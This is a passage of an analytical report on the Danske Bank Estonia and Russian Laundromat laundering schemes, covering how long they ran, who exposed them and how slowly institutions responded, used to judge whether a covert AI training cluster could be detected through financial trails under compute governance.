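# How long billion-dollar laundering schemes ran, who exposed them, and what this implies for detecting a covert AI cluster

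## What counts as exposure, and how run time is measured

Money laundering means hiding where illegally obtained money came from, usually by sending it through a long series of financial or commercial transactions. UNDP's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Policy*, a rulebook of the United Nations' development agency, describes the usual three stages. Criminals first bring the money into the financial system, for instance by paying cash into an account (placement). They then move it through loans, false invoices and transfers until its origin is hard to trace (layering). Finally, they get it back as apparently legal wealth, such as property or a share in a business (integration). Real schemes skip stages. For example, money stolen by bank transfer is already in the financial system, so it needs no placement. Launderers rely heavily on shell companies, which do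 no real business and exist to hold or pass on money while hiding its owner. Nobody knows how much money is laundered worldwide. The Council of the EU's estimate of €715 billion to €1.87 trillion a year is so wide that it is closer to a guess than a measurement.

Investigators, courts and journalists have documented four large operations well enough to ask how long each ran and who exposed it. The Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, moved about €200 billion for customers from outside Estonia. The Russian Laundromat moved between $20 billion and $80 billion out of Russia, according to *Russia Laundered Millions via Danske Bank Estonia*, an article by OCCRP, a network of investigative reporters. Insiders looted 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund, and Chinese networks launder cash for drug cartels.

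People who work on AI governance have begun to rely on this history, sometimes without examining it closely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, allows for the possibility that someone continues prohibited development in secret. That would require a covert cluster, meaning a set of AI chips large enough for restricted AI development that runs outside any agreed or legal monitoring system. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that the hardware to train a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, would cost an evader about $441 million. He calls private purchases of that size in market economies "easily detectable", and supports this with a comparison to anti-money-laundering enforcement. He also estimates that a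 training run is worth continuing for about four and a half months at the present pace of progress, and for about two years (740 days) under a strict treaty that slows everyone down; after that, a rival who started later with better hardware and methods would overtake it. The question is therefore whether the financial trail from a secret purchase of AI hardware worth hundreds of millions of dollars would reveal it before the training run ended.

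### What a bank sees, and what it reports

If a company registered in London uses its account at a bank in Tallinn to pay a supplier in Turkey in dollars, the Tallinn bank sends the instruction to its correspondent bank, a bank in New York where it keeps a dollar account. The New York bank debits that account and passes the money to the supplier's bank or to that bank's own correspondent. It has a contract with the Tallinn bank but not with the London company, so it relies on the Tallinn bank to have checked who the company is. Danske's Estonian branch worked this way. Many of its non-resident customers dealt in dollars, which required the branch to go through US banks, according to court papers from the US Department of Justice.

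Danske Bank's branch in Tallinn could not see much more. The main source on the Danske case is the *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018), which the bank's board commissioned from the Copenhagen law firm Bruun & Hjejle. The firm also advises Danske on other matters, so it does not call its investigation impartial. The report explains that a bank in the middle of a payment chain may know only the parties immediately before and after its own customer, their banks and countries, the amounts, and whatever descriptions the senders entered. If the customer is a shell company that receives money from one shell company and pays it to another, the bank cannot see the real source or the real recipient. A launderer can move them further away by adding more companies, which is cheap.

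When a bank notices that something looks wrong, it can file a suspicious activity report (called a "suspicious transaction report" in many countries), which is a confidential report about a transaction or customer. The threshold for reporting is low. Estonian law from 2008 required a report whenever a bank knew of laundering, suspected it, or had reasonable grounds to suspect it, and the bank did not have to establish that a crime had happened. The report goes to the financial intelligence unit, the national agency that analyses such reports and passes leads to investigators. The agency has powers that a bank lacks, such as exchanging information with foreign authorities. The American unit, FinCEN, also publishes studies of trends across the reports it receives, including an August 2025 study of Chinese laundering networks.

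Banks review alarms about odd-looking payments before deciding which to report. In 2019, Danske Bank registered 286,000 alarms about unusual customer behaviour and sent 16,489 reports to the authorities, roughly one for every 17 alarms. Most alarms are presumably innocent, but a bank can also fail at this review without anyone outside noticing, as a case against Nordea, a Helsinki-based bank, shows. According to ABC Color's *Condenan al banco Nordea a multa de 20,7 millones* (2026), a court found the bank partly guilty over events between 2012 and 2015, after staff had shelved more than 200,000 cases instead of reporting them.

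### Four dates

The word "lasted" is slippery for a crime that nobody announced. Four dates pin it down.

The first transaction is the earliest payment known to belong to the scheme. Investigators tend to start where their mandate or records begin, so the scheme may be older. Bruun & Hjejle examined the period from 1 February 2007, the day Danske completed its purchase of the Finnish bank that owned the Estonian business. But the department for non-resident customers had existed since June 1998. About a third of the roughly 10,000 customers under investigation were already there when Danske took over, so any run time counted from 2007 is a minimum.

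The first warning is the earliest specific warning about the scheme to reach someone with the power to stop it. For example, a letter that names the bank, the kind of transaction and the rough amounts counts if it reaches a board, a supervisor or a prosecutor, but not if it reaches only a colleague. A remark that Baltic banks with Russian clients are risky is too general. The date stays the same even if the recipient did not believe the warning.

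The stop date is when the main flow of money ended. It can be slightly imprecise because some accounts close later than others. Danske closed most of the business in the second half of 2015 and the last accounts in early 2016, and the Danish FSA, Denmark's financial supervisor, also dates the end of the closure to January 2016. Fines and guilty pleas don't indicate when the money stopped. Danske pleaded guilty in the United States in December 2022, almost seven years afterward.

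Public exposure is the first publication that described the scheme in substance, and deciding which publication qualifies takes judgement. In January 2010, Estonian media connected Danske Bank's Estonian branch with an alleged laundering scheme involving a currency exchange company and one particular customer (Reiners and Smith 2019, *Danske Bank Money Laundering Case Study*). The reports correctly hinted at the scheme, but readers would not have learned from them that the branch had thousands of such customers. Danske's exposure is usually dated to 2017, when the Danish newspaper Berlingske published its investigation. Accepting the 2010 stories would move that date seven years earlier.

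Run time is the time from the first transaction to the stop date, and response lag is the time from the first warning to the stop date. An invented case shows how much both depend on the choice of stop date. A company that claims to import furniture starts passing criminal money through a small bank in January 2010. In January 2014 an accountant at the bank writes to the chief executive with account numbers and amounts. The chief executive delays, a correspondent bank loses patience, and the accounts close in January 2016. A newspaper obtains the accountant's letter and publishes the story in January 2020.

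| What someone measures | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response lag | First warning, January 2014 | Stop date, January 2016 | 2 years |
| Run time | First transaction, January 2010 | Stop date, January 2016 | 6 years |
| Time until the public knew | First transaction, January 2010 | Public exposure, January 2020 | 10 years |

A prosecutor who must prove that the chief executive knew might charge two years of conduct, an auditor with the ledgers would say six, and the newspaper could truthfully write that the affair had stayed secret for ten. None of them has reason to mention the four years before the accountant wrote the letter, but those years are the most relevant to the detection rate, which is the chance per year that someone finds a scheme that is still hidden.

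Real cases vary in the same way. For Danske, Bruun & Hjejle cover 2007 to 2015, while the US court filings, as Euronews (2022) reported, date the fraud from 2008 to 2016. Estimates of the response lag differ more. US prosecutors said Danske knew of illicit transactions by February 2014 at the latest, which leaves a lag of just under two years. But in June 2007 Russia's central bank had written to the Danish supervisor about "billions of rubles monthly" in doubtful transactions by the Estonian bank's clients, and the supervisor had forwarded the letter to Danske's executives within days. Measured from that letter, the lag is more than eight years. The prosecutors' "at least by" date is consistent with the earlier warning, because they needed a date by which they could show that the bank knew, which can be later than the date it was first told.

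### Noticed, stopped, published

A scheme may be called "exposed" when someone notices it, when the public learns of it, or when the money stops. At Danske these events were years apart: a warning came in 2007, the flow had ended by early 2016, and the press described the business only in 2017. Publicity can help stop a scheme while money is still moving, but that has to be shown case by case. The 2010 stories about the branch show that publicity does not automatically have this effect.

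Different people can also be responsible for each event. In December 2013 the head of the markets department at Danske's Estonian branch sent an internal report titled "Whistleblowing disclosure" to Copenhagen. The business ended after the branch lost its remaining dollar correspondent and the Estonian supervisor issued a highly critical inspection report. Berlingske later obtained the whistleblower's report and shared it with OCCRP and the Guardian. The whistleblower, the supervisor and the journalists can each be said to have exposed Danske, but in each case "exposed" refers to a different event. A table of cases with a single "exposed by" column could record only one of the three.

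The possible exposers fall into five groups, and the borders need a rule or two.

- An insider is someone who works or has worked for the bank, or for the scheme itself, and passes on what they know, whether to a superior, an authority or a reporter.
- A journalist publishes. Very often the documents came from an insider, in which case both had a part in it.
- A domestic authority is a supervisor, police force, prosecutor or financial intelligence unit in the country where the bank or branch that handled the money is licensed. Danske has two such countries. The Estonian supervisor was responsible for anti-money-laundering checks at the branch and the Danish one for how the group as a whole governed itself, a split that left each with part of the picture.
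- A foreign authority is any other state's, such as Russia's central bank or the US Department of Justice in the Danske case.
- Bank reporting covers suspicious activity reports from banks and other regulated firms, and also the correspondent bank that ends a relationship because it dislikes what it sees.

The last group is easy to overcount. From 2007 on, the Estonian branch filed suspicious activity reports on 653 of its non-resident customers, but the business continued for years. If every filing counted as exposure, banks would get credit for exposing schemes they were running themselves. A filing therefore counts here only if it led the authorities to the scheme.

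### Suspicious money and proven money

The best-known figure for Danske, €200 billion, counts all the money that came in from outside to the non-resident customers and went out again over nine years, in every currency, converted into euros. By September 2018, Bruun & Hjejle's team had examined about 6,200 of these customers, those with the most warning signs, and deemed nearly all of them suspicious. The team expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious too, but didn't estimate how large, because it had reviewed customers rather than single transactions, and a company that makes suspicious payments may also make ordinary trade payments. *The Danske Bank Money Laundering Scandal* (Bjerregaard and Kirchmaier, 2019), a teaching case for business students, misreports the total as "over €200bn of suspicious transactions", and many news stories make the same mistake.

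The team labelled a customer "suspicious" if it found grounds for suspicion that it could not dispel. For about 3,500 of the 6,200 customers, the main ground was an address or other detail shared with other suspicious customers. For about 1,700, it was a mismatch between the turnover in their public accounts and the money that ran through the bank. These are good reasons to investigate, and having so many such cases is damning for the branch, but they do not show that any given euro came from a crime. Bruun & Hjejle stated that nothing it found allowed it to conclude that laundering had taken place.

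The US Department of Justice uses another measure, the $160 billion that Danske processed through American banks for these customers. Danske pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud for misleading the US banks to keep its dollar accounts. The conviction did not require anyone to trace the $160 billion to crimes.

Courts have established laundering for much smaller sums. Dagens PS's *Kvinna tvättade 29 miljarder genom Danske Bank*, a Swedish news report, describes a Danish appeal court upholding a nine-year prison sentence for a woman whose Copenhagen firm set up and ran shell companies with accounts at the branch. The court convicted her of aiding the laundering of 29 billion kroner, a little under €4 billion, or about 2 per cent of the famous total. It did not know which crimes had produced the money, and held that it did not need to know. Estonian prosecutors suspected the Estonian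 arm of Swedbank, another Nordic bank with a Baltic business, of laundering more than €100 million. ERR News' *Former finance regulator* recounts that they dropped the case after two years because they could not gather the evidence to prove that the funds had a criminal origin. A low proven sum can mean that little laundering took place, or that the proof was in a country that would not supply it.

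## Exposure by an insider: Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Danske Bank acquired its Estonian business when it bought Sampo Bank of Finland and its three small Baltic subsidiaries for a little over €4 billion. The Estonian subsidiary grew out of two banks founded in 1992, just after the Soviet Union collapsed. One of them had sought customers in Moscow and St Petersburg and opened an office in Moscow in 1997. According to Bruun & Hjejle, about a quarter of the customers the investigators later judged suspicious already had accounts when Danske took over.

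### How the business worked

At any one time the branch had between 3,000 and 4,000 of these non-resident customers. They came from 90 countries, mainly Russia, the United Kingdom and the British Virgin Islands. They made up only 2 to 4 per cent of the branch's customers but accounted for about 40 per cent of the value of its payments.

Many of these customers were British limited liability partnerships, which let their real owners stay hidden. They served as middle links in chains of shell companies and often sent money on soon after receiving it. The branch lent these customers almost nothing. It made its money from payments, currency exchange and bond trading.

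A few customers were unregulated intermediaries that moved money for clients in Russia and neighbouring countries, and the branch did not know who those clients were. The branch provided ten of these intermediaries with a service based on Russian government bonds. Buying a bond for roubles in Russia and selling it for dollars abroad moves money out of the country without an international bank payment. An internal memo of October 2013 recommended the service as faster and cheaper than paying through a Russian bank. An earlier draft stated that clients could use the service for money laundering, but a member of the branch's management had those words removed.

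Non-resident customers brought in about 1.5 billion kroner over nine years, or roughly €200 million. That was about one euro for every thousand that passed through their accounts, which is very little for the risk. But the branch came to depend on them. Their share of its profits before credit losses rose from 49 per cent in 2007 to 99 per cent in 2013, so closing the business would have left the branch with little reason to exist.

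Head office in Copenhagen could not look into the accounts. Danske had planned to move the Baltic banks onto its own computer system but abandoned this in August 2008 because of the cost. The group's software for monitoring customers and payments therefore never covered Estonia, where staff did most of the checking by hand. Many customer files were in Estonian or Russian. Reports from the branch had to pass through three levels of management in 2007 and five by 2014.

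Head office in Copenhagen could see the profits, though. The branch held about 0.5 per cent of the group's assets and in 2011 produced 10.7 per cent of its pre-tax profit. A presentation to the board of directors in May 2011 praised Estonia's return on equity, which had reached 58 per cent before loan losses, without mentioning the non-resident customers who produced much of it. In October 2012 a member of the executive board scribbled on a memo that he or she would like to know why these customers wanted an account with the Estonian bank at all. More than a year passed before anyone from Copenhagen pursued the question properly.

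### Warnings that went back to the branch

The Estonian supervisor inspected the bank in March and April 2007, within weeks of the takeover, and reported in August that staff were not examining non-resident customers well enough. The supervisor ordered improvements, and the branch reported back that it had closed 597 accounts that year.

The Russian central bank's letter arrived in between, on 8 June. Danske's executive board and board of directors both discussed it on 7 August. On 27 August Danske's lawyers and compliance staff told the Danish supervisor that its Estonian counterpart had just inspected the branch and had no "material observations". The branch did not send Copenhagen an English summary of that inspection until 20 September, and the summary was critical. Bruun & Hjejle remark that the opposite answer to the supervisor would have been more correct.

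The Danish supervisor also asked Danske's chief auditor, who relied on local auditors in Tallinn and reported nothing of note. The supervisor passed this answer on to Estonia, and the matter went no further. A follow-up inspection in 2009 found the branch much improved, although some customer files still did not comply with the rules.

By March 2010 the executive board was looking at figures that showed the branch had a 30 per cent "market share" of suspicious activity reports in Estonia. One participant said this was because Danske had higher standards than other Estonian banks. Another worried about all the Russian transfers and, according to the minutes, was reassured that the Russian central bank had agreed to them. The central bank had complained about the transfers less than three years earlier.

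In February 2012 the Estonian supervisor told its Danish counterpart that the branch's concentration of customers from risky countries was no accident. The Danish supervisor asked Danske about this, found the first reply unsatisfactory and asked again. The second reply described the branch's procedures in detail, and the supervisor provisionally accepted them.

In spring 2013 the Russian central bank sent a list of suspicious customers, and the two supervisors repeated the exercise. In October 2012 the Danish supervisor had written to the US Federal Reserve in support of Danske's application to open a branch in New York. According to an internal Danske email of April 2013, the supervisor was now "very worried" because it had vouched for the bank to the Americans. The Estonian branch arranged a meeting with the head of the Estonian supervisor, took the minutes itself, and wrote in them that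 its rules met the requirements. The Estonian supervisor added that the branch's appetite for risk looked above average. Danske's lawyers sent the minutes to the Danish supervisor to reassure it.

According to the Danish FSA, the Estonian supervisor then asked the branch for documents on the listed customers and found no significant breaches. The Danes repeatedly suggested an inspection that both supervisors could attend. The Estonians eventually inspected alone, in 2014.

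In both 2012 and 2013, the supervisors' inquiries went wrong because the answers came from the people under suspicion. The Estonian supervisor asked the Danish supervisor, which asked Danske's head office, which asked the branch. The branch's answer then came back by the same route and carried more authority with each institution that passed it on. When Estonian inspectors examined the branch in the summer of 2014, they reviewed its conduct up to 31 December 2013 and concluded that its system for monitoring customers was effectively not working. The 2013 check of documents had therefore passed a system that failed inspection the following year. Visiting in person did not guarantee that inspectors would find the problems either, since the 2009 visit had produced only a mild result.

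The Danish FSA argues in its defence that European rules made Estonia responsible for anti-money-laundering checks at the branch, and that employees there hid violations from both Copenhagen and the Estonian supervisor. Concealment is a reasonable excuse for believing the replies of 2012 and 2013, but a weaker one for 2007. A critical report already existed then, and although head office misdescribed it, the Danish FSA could have asked its Estonian counterpart what the inspectors had found.

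In June 2013, one of the branch's correspondent banks for dollars told Danske it wanted to end the relationship because of money-laundering concerns. The branch sent the bank a closure notice, effective from 1 August, with a three-month notice period. Another correspondent bank seems to have taken over the work, so the payments continued.

The departure prompted executives in Copenhagen to order a review of the non-resident business, and staff there noted that abnormally high profits are usually a warning sign. At a meeting in October 2013, one executive suggested that the business might have to shrink. Thomas Borgen, the chief executive, asked for "a middle ground" and a further discussion elsewhere. Bruun & Hjejle found no sign that this discussion took place.

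### Wilkinson's email and the audit

Howard Wilkinson, who headed Danske's Baltic trading unit from 2007 to 2014 according to Insurance Journal (2018), came across the problem in summer 2012 while helping a colleague who needed financial information on a client, a British partnership. He recalls in Fraud Conference News' *‘Accidental Whistleblower' Decries Corporate Irresponsibility* that he paid one pound to download its accounts from Companies House, the British company register. The accounts were false, and according to the Allard Prize, which later honoured him, accounts marked as dormant were moving tens of millions of dollars.

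Anyone could have read the client's filing for a pound, but only someone inside the bank could compare it with the client's real payments. Investigators later made the same comparison and became suspicious of about 1,700 customers.

Wilkinson raised the false accounts within the branch. He said an employee then helped the client file new ones, which were also false. In September 2013 the branch decided to close the bank accounts of this client and several related ones. On 27 December 2013, about a year and a half after the download, Wilkinson emailed a member of the executive board and staff in Baltic banking, compliance and internal audit. He accused the branch of knowingly dealing with criminals and wrote that the client's owners apparently included the Putin family and the FSB, Russia's security service. Bruun & Hjejle reported the ownership claim without confirming it. Wilkinson named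 three more clients on 9 January and sent further reports in March and April 2014.

Danske's internal auditors had given the branch the best of four ratings for its anti-money-laundering work in November 2012 and the second best in August 2013. Head office now sent auditors from outside the branch. Within six weeks, on 5 February 2014, they wrote that they could not identify the real owners or the source of the funds. An employee had told three of them that the branch did not record the owners because doing so could cause trouble for the clients if the Russian authorities asked. The auditors recommended an independent review of every non-resident customer. Borgen replied that the bank should consider stopping new business at once and winding down the rest in a controlled way.

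The bank acted much more slowly than this exchange suggests. On 7 February a working group decided to accept no new offshore customers and to end all business with intermediaries. Within a week it had allowed exceptions for new customers. It also heard that the intermediary business was fully closed, but some intermediaries continued to make payments. The compliance department advised against telling the authorities because it did not yet have "any suspicion of money laundering", which is hard to reconcile with what the auditors had just written.

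Danske's legal department hired an outside firm to investigate possible misconduct by senior staff, but two members of the executive board overruled the decision. The job went to the compliance department instead, with a list of Wilkinson's allegations that left out the one about collusion between staff and customers. The auditors wanted an independent review, but the branch did the review itself, and account managers wrote memos about their own customers. Another consultancy examined only procedures and found 17 deficiencies, all critical or significant.

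In June 2014 an executive proposed to the board of directors that the bank leave the offshore business. Borgen thought a quick exit unwise because it could lower the price of any sale. That October, after Wilkinson had left the bank, the auditors told the executive board that his allegations had "all been investigated", although they had not.

### How the money stopped

In September 2014 the Estonian supervisor sent the branch a draft of its new inspection report. A compliance employee in Copenhagen called the summary close to the worst they had ever read in the field, and thought the bank should close all its foreign business if half of it was right. The branch fully accepted one of the supervisor's 35 observations and rejected 28. Someone told the executive board there was "no cause for panic". The final report, dated 12 December, was just as harsh as the draft.

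Even so, in the first half of 2015 the branch apparently meant to keep most of these customers. By its own count, their number fell only from 2,890 to 2,569 by early June. On 7 July Danske promised the Estonian supervisor that it would leave the non-resident business, and on 15 July the supervisor issued its formal order. The next day the correspondent bank that cleared most of the branch's dollar payments got in touch about payments that made it uncomfortable. By September it had reviewed ten of the branch's largest dollar customers and was satisfied with only one.

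The branch then closed the business quickly. In 2015 it sent termination notices to 2,261 customers by late September and closed the department on 23 December, leaving only a few accounts to close in early 2016.

Most of the delay therefore came after the first warning. The table counts from 1 February 2007, when Danske took over, and uses 23 December 2015 as the stop date.

| Warning | Date | Years after takeover | Years before stop date |
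|---|---|---|---|
| Russian central bank's letter | June 2007 | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| First critical Estonian inspection report | August 2007 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Estonian concerns, relayed by the Danish supervisor | February 2012 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Russian list of suspicious customers | April 2013 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| First correspondent bank wants to leave | June 2013 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Wilkinson's email | December 2013 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
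| Draft of the 2014 Estonian inspection report | September 2014 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Main dollar correspondent objects | July 2015 | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The run time is at least 8.9 years, and the response lag is 8.5 years. If the suspicious business began when the non-resident department opened in June 1998, the run time would be about 17.5 years, but no investigation has established how much of the early business was suspicious.

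Wilkinson's email arrived 726 days before the department closed. Rahman estimates that the longest worthwhile AI training run under a strict treaty would last 740 days. If an insider reported such a run on its first day and the response was as slow as Danske's, the run would be almost finished by the time anyone stopped it. But Danske's managers had a profitable business to protect, and an outside authority that received the same email might have acted much faster.

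### The press and the investigation

Danske did not review past payments when it closed the accounts, but began to do so after the press became interested. On 20 March 2017, Berlingske and foreign partners published leaked bank records on the Russian Laundromat, some of whose money had passed through the branch. In September they reported on the Azerbaijani Laundromat, a similar scheme. Danske admitted major control failures that month, and in December its board formally ordered the investigation whose findings Bruun & Hjejle published on 19 September 2018.

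The law firm ran two inquiries, one into who was responsible and one into the customers. For the first, it searched more than 40 email accounts and questioned 49 people. For the second, it loaded 87 million payments by all the branch's customers into a search system and picked out every customer with a foreign address, owner or other link abroad. There were about 15,000 of them, and their 9.5 million payments came to the well-known total of roughly €200 billion. Danske's own compliance staff and two accounting firms did much of the work, under the law firm's instructions.

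The investigators started with the customers who had the most warning signs. They found nearly all of the first 6,200 suspicious, but this result is weak evidence about the remaining 8,800, who had fewer warning signs. The investigators also reported 42 employees and agents to the Estonian financial intelligence unit, and the bank reported eight former employees to the police. However, the law firm concluded that the board, its chairman and Borgen had not breached their legal duties to the bank. That conclusion warrants more caution than the payment figures, because the board was the firm's client.

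The branch's own reporting looks poor by comparison. It had reported 653 non-resident customers, only 6.5 per cent of the department's total, and 760 customers in the wider group of 15,000. Bruun & Hjejle do not say how many of the 760 were among the 6,200 suspicious customers, but even if all were, the branch had reported only about 12 per cent of the suspicious customers at the time. The financial intelligence unit had asked about 1,007 customers of the non-resident department. They accounted for 30 per cent of its questions to the branch but only 13 per cent of the branch's reports, so the unit seems to have been more suspicious of them than the branch was.

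### Did the whistleblower expose it?

People often credit Wilkinson with exposing the scheme, rightly if that means he made head office understand what it owned. Bruun & Hjejle attribute that change to his reports and the audit they set off. Copenhagen seems unlikely to have got there without him. The departing correspondent bank had already prompted a review, but the summary sent to executives in October 2013 still described the branch's procedures as "resilient". Wilkinson supplied a named customer, a false document that anyone could check and an accusation against staff, which made it much harder for head office to send the question back to the branch and accept its answer.

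The insider did not end the business, though, and his employer restricted the reach of his reports. It probably took both the Estonian supervisor and the main dollar correspondent bank to end it, and their effects are hard to separate because they acted a day apart. Danske had promised to leave the business a week before the correspondent got in touch, which suggests that the supervisor's pressure mattered. But the branch had been announcing reductions since 2014 while keeping most of its customers, and it could ignore a promise more easily than the loss of its dollar payments.

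Wilkinson may have helped here indirectly. An internal email of 3 April 2014 mentions an informal call in which the Estonian supervisor heard about a whistleblower, and the decisive inspection began in June. But the supervisor had worried about the branch for years and had already carried out a narrower inspection in March, so the call may have made no difference.

Correspondent banks deserve less credit than the dates suggest. They had processed the branch's dollars for years, and when one left in 2013, another replaced it. Insurance Journal reported that Deutsche Bank, a former correspondent of the branch, later argued that a correspondent has only a limited need to know who is behind a payment. A bank that holds this view will usually notice a scheme late, if at all.

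Berlingske's first story on the branch's part in the Laundromat appeared 15 months after the department closed, so it cannot have stopped the laundering there. Without the press, however, the past payments might have stayed unexamined. The reporting also helped the investigators directly. They put about 500 customers in the suspicious group mainly because public sources had already linked them to laundering schemes. The Danish supervisor opened its own investigation only in 2017 and ended it in May 2018 with eight orders and eight reprimands.

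### Penalties and rewards

Danske pleaded guilty in the United States in December 2022 as part of a settlement with American and Danish authorities. Dagens PS's *Nordea riskerar miljardböter i historiskt penningtvättsmål* puts the total at 15.3 billion kroner (about €2 billion), including a Danish fine of 3.5 billion kroner (€470 million). The Paypers' *Nordea faces almost USD 1 billion fine request in Danish AML case* (2026) puts the Danish fine lower, at €332 million, and describes it as a quarter of the €1.3 billion in suspicious transactions that Danish authorities had identified. The €1.3 billion is less than 1 per cent of the money that went through the accounts.

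The bank's American probation ended in December 2025. Its chief executive said that all formal proceedings with regulators over the Estonian business were complete, according to Bloomberg Law's *Danske Bank Says DoJ Probation Over Estonia Scandal Has Ended* (2025). Shareholders are still waiting for compensation from a fund set up by the SEC, the American securities regulator. A court approved a plan for the fund in July 2026, and investors have until 9 April 2027 to claim, according to RCB Fund Services' *Der Danske Bank Fair Fund eröffnet das Antragsverfahren zur Entschädigung berechtigter Anleger* (2026).

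In Estonia, prosecutors charged six former employees in 2023. OCCRP's *Estonia Charges Former Danske Bank Staff With Money Laundering* (2023) reports the allegation that they hid the scheme from the rest of the bank and ran it for personal benefit. The charges cover at least $1.6 billion and €6 million, according to ERR News's *Photos*. All six denied the charges when the trial opened that November, according to The Baltic Times' *Former employees of Danske Bank's Estonian branch plead not guilty* (2023). In Denmark, the woman who ran shell companies received nine years, and her Lithuanian co-defendant received six.

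No senior executive has gone to prison. Borgen resigned in 2018 and will not face trial, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *No Danske executives to be prosecuted*. In 2022 a Danish court rejected a claim by 155 investors, who sought 2.4 billion kroner from him. One reason, according to the Norwegian news report *Domstol* in E24, was that the court did not think what he knew in 2014 was significant enough for the share price to require an announcement.

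Wilkinson had wanted to stay anonymous, but someone leaked his name to an Estonian newspaper in September 2018, according to *Howard Wilkinson*, a profile by the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group whose chairman is his lawyer. In 2020 he received a fraud examiners' award and a share of the Allard Prize, which *Danske Bank whistleblower Howard Wilkinson awarded Allard Prize* (Orr, 2020) describes as recognition of his courage. No government is publicly known to have paid him a reward. In 2026 the National Whistleblower Center was campaigning against FinCEN rules that, in its view, would nullify the American law meant to encourage people like him.

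## Exposure by journalists with leaked records: the Russian Laundromat

Some of the money that reached Danske's Estonian branch came from the Russian Laundromat, a scheme that used Moldovan courts to move money out of Russia between 2010 and 2014. Moldovan officials had known about parts of the scheme for more than two years before journalists, who are usually credited with exposing it, explained it to the public.

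### One lawsuit, step by step

On 22 October 2010 a British company called Valemont Properties asked a court in Chișinău, the Moldovan capital, to make two Russian companies and a young Moldovan man pay a debt. It claimed that they had guaranteed a loan it had made to another British company. RISE Moldova, a group of reporters who investigated the scheme with OCCRP, identifies this as the scheme's first case.

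The loans in these cases were fictitious, and the same hidden owner probably stood behind both lender and borrower. The Russian companies wanted to send money abroad, and the debts gave them a reason. Having a Moldovan guarantor gave a Moldovan court grounds to hear a case between foreign companies. The guarantor in this case worked at Chișinău airport. He told reporters that a man he met in a restaurant had offered to make him a branch manager, and that he earned $100 in four months. He also said he once signed a paper for a court stating that he had no objection to a trial.

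The judge certified the debt and ordered the guarantors to pay. A judicial executor, who enforces court rulings, opened an account at Moldindconbank, one of Moldova's largest banks. The Russian companies paid billions of roubles into it. The money then went to Valemont's account at Trasta Komercbanka, a Latvian bank, and from there Valemont could send it anywhere.

The organisers repeated this for more than three years, usually with debts of $100 million to $800 million. Because nobody contested the claims, the courts issued the orders within five days. Anticoruptie.md's *18 bln USD laundered through the judiciary in Moldova since 2010 (I)*, an investigation by Moldovan journalists, found that most of the judges ruled on the day they received the claim. They relied on unauthenticated photocopies. One order for $800 million bears the signature of a judge who later produced a passport showing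 that he was on holiday in Italy that day.

The forgeries were also careless. Many of the later claims rested on promissory notes, which are written promises to pay a fixed sum. OCCRP's *Grand Theft Moldova* (2015) describes one with the company's name spelled "Golbridge" in the text and "Goldbridge" on the rubber stamp.

The method was also very cheap. Moldovan courts charged 3 per cent of the sum in dispute, or $15 million on a $500 million claim, until parliament capped the fee in May 2010, five months before Valemont's lawsuit. OCCRP published a court order for $500 million that shows a fee of 25,000 lei, or about $2,000.

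### Why the banks accepted the money

A court order normally means a judge has heard both sides of a dispute. Here both sides were working together, so no one in court would challenge the documents. The order still carried a court's authority, and each institution further along the chain could rely on it.

The Russian companies could use the order to explain at home why so much money was leaving the country and would not come back. Moldindconbank could not legally refuse a court-ordered transfer, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Massive Russian Financial Flows Through Moldova Show Small Jurisdictions Matter*. However, no law required it to keep serving customers who repeatedly appeared with almost identical debts. Trasta received the money from an account under a court's control. Banks further west had less reason to ask questions when the money reached them, because Trasta was inside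 the European Union.

The judges had an excuse as well. One told Anticoruptie.md that he had no right to ask whose money it was. The German Marshall Fund confirms that Moldovan law made the financial intelligence unit, not judges, responsible for spotting laundering. But the unit was losing its powers just as the scheme began. In November 2010 the Constitutional Court annulled its right to suspend suspicious transactions, and in April 2011 parliament allowed courts to overrule its decisions to block them. *The Russian Laundromat* (Tofilat and Negruta, 2019) describes these changes as deliberate help for the launderers. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove intent. Parliament reversed the 2011 change in July 2014 because, according to the note accompanying the new law, it had made large-scale laundering possible.

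### How much money

The usual figures come from OCCRP. *The Russian Laundromat* (2014) counted 19 Russian banks and more than 20 judges in 15 courts, who issued more than 50 orders. *The Russian Laundromat Exposed* (2017) put the total laundered at $20.8 billion, of which about $8 billion left directly from Moldindconbank and nearly $13 billion went through Trasta. Between 2011 and 2014, the 21 shell companies at the centre of the scheme made 26,746 payments to 96 countries.

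OCCRP may have counted claims instead of orders. Anticoruptie.md counted 53 claims, of which the judges granted 29 and refused 24. If Anticoruptie.md is right, almost half the claims failed. But a refusal cost the launderers little, because they could pay another $2,000 and try a different court.

Tofilat and Negruta, who work for two anti-corruption groups, put the total at about $70 billion. They took the roughly $80 billion that entered Moldovan banks from former Soviet countries between 2010 and 2014 and subtracted exports and remittances. The remainder has no obvious economic explanation, and the inflow did fall from $21 billion in 2014 to $3.2 billion in 2015. But the central bank says the unexplained money came from deposits, loans and derivatives trades between banks. *Comunicat de presa*, the reply from the financial intelligence unit (SPCSB), attributes about $22 billion to the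 court orders and notes that banks do not have to report transactions with each other. Payment records therefore support only the figure of $21 billion or $22 billion. The rest may also have been dirty, but nobody has shown that it went through the courts.

### Officials knew first

Moldovan police came close to the organisers two years before the first lawsuit. In July 2008, while investigating a $4 million fraud, they raided offices in Chișinău and found three boxes of rubber stamps belonging to offshore companies. Less than two weeks later, they returned everything on orders from above. OCCRP found that the launderers later used the same stamps on documents for the courts. One of the companies, Mirabax, won a court order for $580 million in April 2013. The scheme did not exist yet at the time of the raid, so the raid does not count as a first warning, but a proper investigation might have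 prevented the scheme.

The first clear warning came in February 2012, when a Moldovan newspaper reported that a local woman had taken on a debt of $300 million. The chief anti-corruption prosecutor soon announced a criminal investigation. In mid-2012 the country's Supreme Security Council discussed the money flows and recommended a prompt investigation. The governor of the central bank, the prosecutor general and the head of the anti-corruption centre all attended the meeting.

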